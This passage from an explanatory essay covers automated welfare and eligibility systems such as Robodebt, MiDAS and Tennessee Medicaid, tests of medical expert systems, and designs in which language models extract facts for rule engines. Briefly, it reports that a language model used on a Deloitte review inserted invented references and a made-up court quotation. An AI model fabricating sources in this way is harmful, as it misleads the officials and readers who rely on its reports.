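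The government stopped basing debts solely on averages in November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the commission's summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The commission's hearings later brought out thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers, and the claimants alleged that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government settled that claim before trial, so no court has ruled on it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including payments to people who became mentally ill after a false debt contributed to a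 relative's death. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

The commission also recommended that agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted almost all of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but it committed only to consider a legal framework and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against averaging in 2017, finds that the later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes.

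### The Targeted Compliance Framework

A second Australian system shows how a rule can become unlawful while its code stays the same. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, tracks whether unemployed people meet conditions such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. People who miss requirements collect demerits, and the penalties rise from suspending their payments to cancelling them.

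In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over some cancellations so that they could consider the person's circumstances, but the computer system went on cancelling payments automatically. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Officials took about ten months to stop the cancellations after learning of the problem.

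The number is far smaller than Robodebt's, but losing an entire income can be worse than receiving a false debt. The person had missed the requirements and the rule fired as its programmers intended, so faulty data does not explain these cancellations. The system did not provide for the judgement that the amended law required.

The employment department also commissioned a review from the consultancy Deloitte, which it published in August 2025. Deloitte found that staff could not reliably trace the system's rules back to the legislation behind them, and that the software had defects. If every rule had recorded the section of law it implemented, staff could have listed the rules affected by the 2022 amendment on the day it passed. The Nationality Act program linked its rules to the law in this way in 1983, and Catala, a French programming language for tax and benefit law, was designed around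 such links.

Deloitte's report calls for some caution because it contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt. The firm had used a language model to help prepare the report, and it later corrected the text and refunded part of its fee. The department maintained that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations. The Ombudsman's separate investigation is stronger evidence of the unlawful cancellations.

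### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with information from employers and other sources, and it could issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. State law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a $1,000 overpayment could lead to a demand for $5,000.

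Fraud requires intent, which wage records don't show. According to the complaint, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS treated that as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the online account where the questionnaire arrived. The complaint also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter, which would produce the same false discrepancies as Robodebt, which began two years later.

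Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes two reports by the state's auditor. According to one, appeals upheld the finding of fraud only 8% of the time. According to the other, the agency failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people missed the deadline to appeal. When the agency re-examined 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, it reversed 93% of them, so the 8% figure was not just a result of people with strong cases being more likely to appeal.

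Human involvement helped less than one might hope. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Staff may not look much further once the computer has labelled a discrepancy as suspected fraud. They may also have received the easier cases, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% is not an exact measure of how much they helped.

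The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own in 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency agreed to revise its forms and continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending. Claimants sued for compensation in 2015, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages, and a court approved a US$20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, counts about 3,000 people in the settlement, far fewer than the agency had wrongly accused. This is partly because the settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022).

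MiDAS had accused thousands of innocent people of fraud because one rule was too broad, but during the pandemic some guilty people avoided penalties because it lacked other rules. Congress created new unemployment benefits in 2020 with their own conditions, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that nobody had programmed MiDAS to handle fraud involving many of them. If someone used false documents to qualify for the new pandemic benefit, the system could not decide that this was fraud or impose a penalty.

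### Arkansas home care

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. From January 2016, an assessor instead asked each person more than 280 questions, and a program used some of the answers to place them in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost a large share of their care. Colin Lecher's 2018 report in The Verge describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved.

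Letters about the cuts did not explain how the program had reached its result. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued for several people affected, and the litigation exposed errors in the software. The Verge reports that the vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. A separate coding error involving cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. The state had not noticed either error, though both were in a formula its designer could read.

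De Liban also found problems with the assessment answers. One man's foot had been amputated, so the assessor recorded that he had no foot problems. A nurse deciding his hours would have seen that the foot was missing. But the answer was literally true, so a trace would show a correct fact leading to the wrong group.

A federal judge ordered the state in 2016 to explain the cuts better. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method. A lower court banned the method in 2018 because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, and the state introduced a different assessment in 2019. Enforcing the state's duties to explain its decisions and to consult before making a rule was enough to end the formula, so the courts never had to decide how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs.

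### Tennessee and other Medicaid systems

People can qualify for Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, in many ways. A person who no longer qualifies as the parent of a young child may still qualify because of a disability. States must check every way a person could qualify before they end that person's coverage, so the decision depends on many rules and on data about the whole household.

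In 2019, Tennessee introduced a new Medicaid eligibility system, which Deloitte built for more than $400 million. Families who had lost coverage sued in March 2020. In August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the system had assigned people to the wrong households, failed to load the right data and ended coverage without considering every way a person might qualify. Thousands of people had lost coverage because of such errors. He ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, disability discrimination law and the constitutional right to due process.

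A simpler error affected far more people in 2023, when states were renewing coverage for everyone on Medicaid after a pause during the pandemic. Federal rules require states to check first whether their existing data show that each person still qualifies. Many systems instead checked the household as a whole. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a child who was clearly eligible could lose coverage because a parent had not returned a form. The federal Medicaid agency warned states in August and announced in September that 30 of them had the problem and that nearly half a million people would regain coverage.

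This error was in the rules, and a careful reader could have found it by comparing the word "individual" in the regulation with "household" in the program. It had probably done harm for years, but its scale was hard to see during routine renewals. It became clear during the mass renewals, when the federal agency could see the same pattern in many states at once. The agency also had the authority to make states stop, which most of the people who spotted Robodebt's fault lacked.

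KFF Health News reported in 2024 that Deloitte had contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states, and that fixes could be slow and expensive. States now have to make another large change to these systems. A federal law of July 2025 requires them to check, in most cases from January 2027, that many adults on Medicaid work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month. People who are "medically frail" are exempt. The law lists some conditions this covers, but the term is still open-textured, and states have to decide which codes in a medical record will count. Someone whose illness appears only in a doctor's notes could lose coverage even if each rule is correct in itself.

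### Faults in rules, data and institutions

All of these systems applied rules that someone could read, but they failed in different places.

| Case | Rules | Data | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | used an average where the law required actual income | tax records lacked fortnightly amounts | officials dropped a legal warning and did not act on tribunal decisions |
| Michigan | treated silence as evidence of fraud | allegedly spread quarterly wages over weeks | notices failed to reach people |
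| Arkansas | left out diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy | literal answers hid serious needs | the state did not consult properly or explain cuts |
| Tennessee | skipped some routes to eligibility | put people in the wrong household | corrections depended on individual appeals and a long lawsuit |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | left out a discretion that Parliament had added | no fault reported | staff could not trace rules to the law and were slow to stop |

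The columns overlap in places. Averaging, for example, was both a rule and a way of inventing missing data. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix. Better tax records would have corrected Robodebt's arithmetic but would not have helped anyone whose payment the compliance framework cancelled.

Readable rules helped most after someone with authority had accepted that there was a fault. Income averaging was simple enough for a tribunal member to see the flaw in a single file. Because the system had treated everyone alike, the government could also identify the debts that used averaging and cancel them together. If thousands of officials had each guessed incomes in their own way, someone would have had to reopen every file. Michigan could not correct all its cases with one calculation, because whether a person had lied depended on facts that MiDAS had never collected.

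Before that point, readable rules made little difference. People who received the decisions knew their own circumstances but usually not the rule. Dobbs knew she needed more than 32 hours of care, but she could not know that the program had miscoded her condition. Lawyers and tribunals could work out the rule, but only in the cases that reached them, and an agency could concede one case and keep applying the rule to the rest. Senior officials could have changed the rule at any time, but in Australia they had promised savings that depended on it, and in Michigan every unanswered questionnaire added a penalty that the state could collect.

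The checks for gaps and contradictions that worked on ONCOCIN would not have stopped Robodebt either, because its rule gave exactly one answer for every total and contradicted no other rule in the program. The department could have stopped it with a much cruder test before the launch, by taking a few hundred past cases for which it already held payslips and comparing the debt calculated from the average with the debt calculated from actual pay.

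## How accurate rule-based systems are when tested

In the 1970s, medical researchers began testing expert systems on past cases. They gave the same cases to doctors, which showed how often specialists disagree with one another.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

The Stanford group tested MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes the first two tests, each on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Specialists approved about 75% of the advice both times. The group had hoped for 90%, but it did not know how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected that MYCIN had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

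*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's charts. The researchers ran MYCIN using only a written summary of each case, which covered the history, examination, laboratory results and hospital stay up to treatment. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth prescription for each patient. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that a program had written some of them.

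| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 2 of 50 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN ranked first, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty specialist. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors covered every treatable infection, but they prescribed more drugs to do it. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues describe MYCIN as more selective.

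The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the judges. Any two judges could be expected to disagree four times in ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. In a later analysis, a Stanford student scored the judges' own prescriptions using the other judges' ratings. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than any of the original prescribers, including MYCIN. MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists on these ten cases, but the test does not show that it was better than the country's leading experts.

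MYCIN could also handle some missing information. One patient had purpura, purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin, which pointed to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues report that MYCIN would have recommended treatment for that infection even if a doctor had overlooked the spots, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results. But every patient in the test had infectious meningitis, so the test didn't include anyone whose main problem lay outside MYCIN's rules, as in McCarthy's cholera example.

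### Programs for all of internal medicine

INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh group built in the 1970s, covered more than 500 diseases. For each disease it stored a list of findings, with numbers for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. The program turned these numbers into points, so it was not purely rule-based. For alcoholic hepatitis, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin added 10 points and jaundice added 4, but the disease lost 15 points if the patient had no history of chronic alcoholism. It also lost up to 40 points for each finding it could not explain. The program normally settled on a diagnosis when its score was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. An auditor could read every number, but the numbers were the builders' estimates, and no single number decided a case.

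In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1969. Each case gives the patient's details, an invited expert's discussion and the pathologist's findings. The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose main diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, for a total of 43 main diagnoses.

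| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated as most likely | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, close to the clinicians' 28 but well short of the invited experts' 35. The test excluded 23 cases because the program did not store the diseases involved and so could not name them. This was a reasonable way to test its reasoning, but the score overstates how useful the program would have been in practice, because a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know whether the program stores the disease. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

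Some of its mistakes occurred because users could not fully describe a case. They had to choose findings from a vocabulary of about 3,550 terms, and the program could not represent time, so it treated a long illness as a single unordered list of findings. In one case it could not distinguish a liver mass pressing on the stomach from a pancreatic one, and it diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis. It also double-counted related findings, as MYCIN did with a fever entered twice. For example, bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, often appears in the urine when its level in the blood is high, but the program counted the two findings separately.

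By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), Eta Berner and her colleagues compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Iliad and Meditel calculated probabilities, while DXplain and QMR used weighted links between findings and diseases, so none was a simple set of if-then rules. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable. Each program received the facts of each case in its developer's vocabulary.

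The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant. An accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the field a grade of C.

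Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, later examined which factors were associated with a correct diagnosis in these cases. All four programs did better when the patient's disease was in the knowledge base. Offering more diagnoses did not make a program more likely to include the right one.

A program with a mediocre score can still remind a doctor of a possible diagnosis. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* describes a trial at three medical centres in which 216 faculty doctors, residents and final-year students worked through difficult cases, operating Iliad or QMR themselves. Their lists of possible diagnoses improved after the consultation, and the students gained the most.

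### What the scores leave out

In all of these tests, people had described the patient's condition in clean terms before the program ran. Someone had felt the abdomen and decided that the spleen was enlarged, and someone had chosen which details of a long hospital stay to include in a summary of a page or two. According to the instructions in Pople (1982), in *Internist-I transcript*, the user enters "whatever positive findings he chooses to divulge".

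The scores therefore measure how well the programs reasoned from prepared facts. They are weak evidence of how the programs would perform on facts taken directly from hospital records, where the code for a drug may have changed or a potassium result may come from a damaged sample. If a program were right about 70 of 100 patients when its facts were clean, and bad records spoiled one in ten of those correct answers, it would be right about 63. None of these tests measured that loss, which could be much smaller or larger. Even XCON, which configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders correctly in daily use, worked from lists of parts in Digital's own catalogue.

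How the cases were prepared also affected the comparison with doctors. In the MYCIN test, the Stanford specialists had to prescribe from the same summaries as the program. This was fair, but it meant they could not examine the patient or ask another question. The clinicians in the INTERNIST-1 test had treated the patients themselves.

### DXplain and language models

Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s and still uses it. It now has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and a vocabulary of over 6,100 findings. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared it with two language models, the March 2024 versions of ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult cases from three medical centres. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases were unpublished, so the answers were unlikely to be in the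 models' training data.

The language models received the text of each case. DXplain could not process it, so six physicians marked the findings, three per case. Two researchers kept the findings that at least two of the three had marked and matched them to DXplain's vocabulary. They entered each case once with all its findings and once with only those the physicians considered relevant to a diagnosis. A system succeeded if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in its top 25 diagnoses.

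| Case information | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings | ChatGPT version 4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| Without laboratory results | 56% | 50% | 42% | 39% |

DXplain led ChatGPT by three patients when laboratory results were included. None of the differences was statistically significant, which suggests the systems performed about equally well. DXplain's lead also depended on receiving every finding. The researchers work in the laboratory that built DXplain, though the six physicians who marked the cases had no part in developing it.

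Preparing clean input takes a lot of judgement. When the three physicians marked the findings in a case, all three agreed on 91% of them. But when they chose the findings relevant to a diagnosis, all three agreed on only 20%, and half of the findings chosen were picked by only one of the three. Two users of the same program could therefore enter quite different findings for the same patient.

Feldman and colleagues could trace several of DXplain's misses to particular entries. One patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain ranked the correct diagnosis too low because it weighted that long duration too heavily against it. The developers could correct that weight. ChatGPT and Gemini had no comparable entry to correct, and they could answer the same question differently at different times. But each of them found the diagnosis in four of the nine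 cases that DXplain missed.

Language models have improved considerably since that test. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from a medical manual. The leading group included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, while Gemini 1.5 was near the bottom. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, even though the researchers left optional reasoning settings off.

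The models were best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. The marking was strict, since a model failed a question if it left out a correct disease or added a wrong one. The cases came from a manual on the web, so some models may have been trained on them.

Language models scored lower on harder cases. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports results on 104 cases with rare diseases or unusual symptoms. Claude 3 Opus did best from the history and examination alone, naming the correct disease as its main diagnosis in 42% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 56% with basic laboratory results and scans. Neither study included DXplain, and the scoring differed too much to compare the percentages directly. But DXplain only matched models from early 2024, so current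 models would very probably beat it on the same 36 cases.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

DXplain's result raises the wider question of whether a readable model has to be less accurate. Researchers have mostly studied this with models that an algorithm learns from past cases. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested about the most readable model possible, a rule that looks at a single attribute. His program, 1R, built a rule from each attribute and kept the rule that made the fewest errors on the training cases. It treated "missing" as one more possible value.

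Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program for learning decision trees, on 16 datasets. He trained both on two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 25 times. On 14 of the datasets, the single rule was on average only 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the tree. It separated edible from poisonous mushrooms with 98.4% accuracy. On the other two, the rule was far less accurate than the tree. In one of these, a chess problem that depended on combinations of many features, the rule scored 67.6% and the tree 99.2%.

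A small gap can also mean that neither method learned much. In a set of breast cancer cases, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 70.3% of the time. The tree was right 72.0% of the time and the single rule 68.7%, which was worse than guessing. Holte showed that simple models can compete with more complicated ones. This does not show that readable models can match opaque ones, because people can also read a small decision tree.

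Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that when data come in a table with meaningful columns, a carefully built readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Her group's program learned a short list of rules from Florida records. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS.

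Rudin also gave a reason to expect this result in other fields. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Researchers can also use a readable model to find mistakes in the data, then correct them and train the model again.

Critics can reply that COMPAS was easy to match. Both it and the short rules were right only about two thirds of the time, which suggests that the records contained little information useful to any model. Finding a good short list of rules can also take more computing and more expert time than training an opaque model. And if a readable model is even three percentage points less accurate, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year will make 3,000 more mistakes.

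Recent benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether readable models are less accurate. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data and found no strict trade-off between readability and accuracy. Each readable model added up a separate curve for every column, so a person could see how, say, age changed the prediction, but none was a set of rules. The same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the best existing methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN cannot be read as a set of rules, but in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of rival methods that had been tuned for four hours.

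Readable models therefore seem to be only slightly less accurate than opaque ones on tabular data in many cases, but the gap is not always zero and may grow as opaque models improve. An organisation can measure it by training both kinds of model on its own past cases. If the gap is a fraction of a percentage point, being able to find a bad rule or a miscoded column is probably worth more than the lost accuracy.

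### Tables, images and speech

Images, speech and free text differ from tables because their raw values mean little on their own. An "age" column means the same thing in every row, but the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph has no fixed meaning. Moving the camera slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows. A spoken word is a long series of air-pressure readings that differs from one speaker to the next. Words in a note are easier to recognise, but their meaning depends on the words around them.

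People can write readable rules for a photograph only after a person or program has turned it into facts such as "the spleen is enlarged". For decades, engineers designed that step by hand. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per photograph, a neural network that learned its own features missed the answer 15.3% of the time, while the best entry with hand-designed features missed it 26.2% of the time. Rudin's group has since built partly readable image models that can, for example, identify a bird by pointing to a similar beak in a training photograph. A neural network still measures the similarity, and nobody can check that step line by line.

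The medical tests avoided this problem because doctors had already examined the patients and read the scans. MYCIN and DXplain received, in effect, one row of a table for each patient, the kind of input on which readable models do best.

### Learned rules and expert rules

Most of the evidence about readable models concerns rules or curves that an algorithm fitted to past cases, so it does not show that rules from an expert's memory would be equally accurate. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two kinds of rules on soybean diseases. Rules based on an expert's knowledge ranked the correct disease first in about 72% of test cases, compared with about 98% for rules a program learned from examples. The two sets were about equally easy to read. This was one narrow task with carefully described plants, but it is a reason not to treat results for learned rules as evidence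 about systems like MYCIN.

Learned rules can reproduce misleading patterns in the records. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One program learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them.

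No physician would have written the rule about asthma, and any physician could see at once that it was dangerous. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not read it to find out what else it had learned.

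## Using language models to read the input and rules to decide

Language models cope with varied wording better than hand-written patterns do, so some developers now use a model to read documents and a rule engine to make the decision. Suppose a parent writes to the bus-pass office: "Maya is 7. We moved in June, so school is now 2.6 miles away instead of 1.4, and we still get income support." A combined system could handle the letter in five steps:

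1. The language model receives the letter and a list of the facts the rules need. It fills in an age of 7, a distance of 2.6 miles and "yes" for income support.
2. Beside each fact, it copies the words it relied on.
3. An ordinary program checks that each value is of the right type and that the copied words appear in the letter.
4. The rule engine applies the three rules and grants the pass.
5. The system stores the letter, the facts, the quotations and the engine's trace together.

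The rules run exactly as they did when a clerk typed in the facts, so if the model enters 1.4 by mistake, rule 1 fails and Maya gets no pass.

### The SARA tests

Tax law is a good subject for testing this design because most questions have one right answer. The standard test is SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), which Nils Holzenberger and colleagues introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). It contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 short invented cases. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from the law and the facts in 276 of the cases, and to calculate how much tax someone owes in the other 100.

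The researchers also translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that the engine gets every case right with these translations. So if a system uses the hand-written rules and gets a case wrong, the model made the error when it turned the case into facts.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three designs for calculating the 100 tax amounts. In the first, the model read the law and the case and worked out the tax itself. In the second, it wrote the rules and the facts as a Prolog program, which the engine ran. In the third, the engine already had the hand-written rules, and the model supplied only the facts, using five similar worked cases as a guide. If a program failed to run properly within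 ten seconds, the researchers counted it as a refusal.

| Model | Design | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | model alone | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | model writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | model writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | model alone | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | model writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | model writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
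| GPT-5 | model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | model writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

All three models did best when they supplied only the facts. GPT-4.1 was the weakest at working out the tax alone but got the most cases right when it supplied only the facts. The second design helped o3, but with it GPT-5 refused to answer a third of the cases. GPT-5 was right on 80% of the cases it did answer, hardly better than the 76% it got right alone.

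The researchers also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. They counted any overpaid tax, the legal penalty of 20% on a large underpayment, and $270 for each refusal, the amount the average American spends on filing. Mistakes by o3 cost an average of $6,432 per return when it worked alone and $47 when it wrote a program. The average for GPT-5 with the hand-written rules was $16. A few very large errors can dominate such averages, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

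Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Reasoners or Translators?* with 12 models and the hand-written rules. The engine improved all 12 models' results on tax amounts, raising GPT-4o from 10% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 88%. But every model did better on the yes-or-no questions without the engine.

Some of that success may come from memory, because SARA has been on the web for years. When the researchers mixed original SARA cases with reworded copies, Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original. They then changed the numbers in the cases and the rules. GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving numbers fell from 98% to 73% without the engine but stayed at 95% with it. The questions may also have become harder, because the new false statements were within about 5% of the true amount. The engine helped less on tax amounts, where Gemini 3 Pro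 lost eight percentage points alone and seven with the engine.

Companies use similar designs for contracts. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe a product from their employer, Delos AI, that translates a contract into rules once and then applies them to each bill. On 400 simulated transactions under four real contracts, the product was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the best model that reread the contract each time. On a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, the scores were 98% and 46%. Both of the product's errors came from its language model, which chose the wrong clause once and passed on incomplete facts once. The transactions arrived as data instead of letters, so this was an easy test of how well the model reads.

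### Twelve fields at 98%

Many applications need more facts than Maya's. Suppose a form has 12 fields and a model reads each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.98 to the 12th power, or about 78%. In the other 22% of cases, the engine applies its rules correctly to at least one false fact and may produce a wrong answer, even though every step can be traced. Some of these errors won't matter, such as reading a distance of 2.6 miles as 2.5.

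The share of cases that are entirely right also depends on whether errors occur together. If they all fall in the same few badly scanned documents, that share could be as high as 98%. If they are independent, the model must read each field correctly 99.83% of the time to reach 98%.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports* tested an older model on 12 questions about each of 84 reports on thyroid surgery. The model agreed with each of two human reviewers about 89% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 99% of the time. If errors were independent, a rate of 89% per question would leave at most a quarter of the reports with all 12 answers right. Agreement also varied widely by question. The model always matched the reviewers on whether the cancer had invaded the lymphatic vessels, but only 75% of the time on whether lymph nodes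 were present.

When the model writes the rules as well as reading the input, the main source of error depends on the subject. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) examined hard questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. On tax amounts, 42% to 52% of the failures came from wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, and about a third came from wrong rules. On state housing law, more than 93% came from choosing or applying the wrong rule. Rules checked by a lawyer could have prevented most of the housing failures, but many of the tax failures would have remained.

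### Quotations, second readings and referrals

A quotation lets a clerk check a fact without rereading the whole letter, and a program can confirm that the quoted words exist. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes such a check but warns that it does not show that the model drew the right conclusion. Maya's letter contains "1.4", so the model could quote it accurately and still give the wrong distance. A quotation also cannot reveal a passage that the model overlooked. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors quotations prevent.

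Jurayj and colleagues tested a second reading by accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed. For GPT-4.1 with the hand-written rules, this reduced wrong answers from 8 to 5 out of 100 cases and raised refusals from 5 to 14. A stricter version, which compared the engine's answer with the model's own calculation, left no wrong answers but refused 53 cases. At $270 per refusal, the stricter check cost $143 per return and the looser one $40. An agency might still prefer the stricter check if a wrong decision could leave someone without an income.

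*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system that accepts a reading when two models agree and sends it to a person when they differ. If both models make the same mistake, the system accepts it. The method works well if the models' errors are independent, so the paper suggests using models from different companies.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* used such a pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to extract 384 fields from orthopaedic studies. Both models were wrong on 15 fields, and on another 14 one was wrong and the other fully right. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only one or two fields. Comparing their answers would still catch any of the 15 where the two wrong answers differed, but an agency should not estimate its risk by multiplying the two error rates.

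People who review the doubtful cases also make mistakes. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 medical reviews that found at least one data extraction error in 85% of them. Staff in Michigan also took part in many wrong fraud findings. A reviewer is probably more useful with the original document open and no label such as "suspected fraud" on the case.

### Drafting the rules

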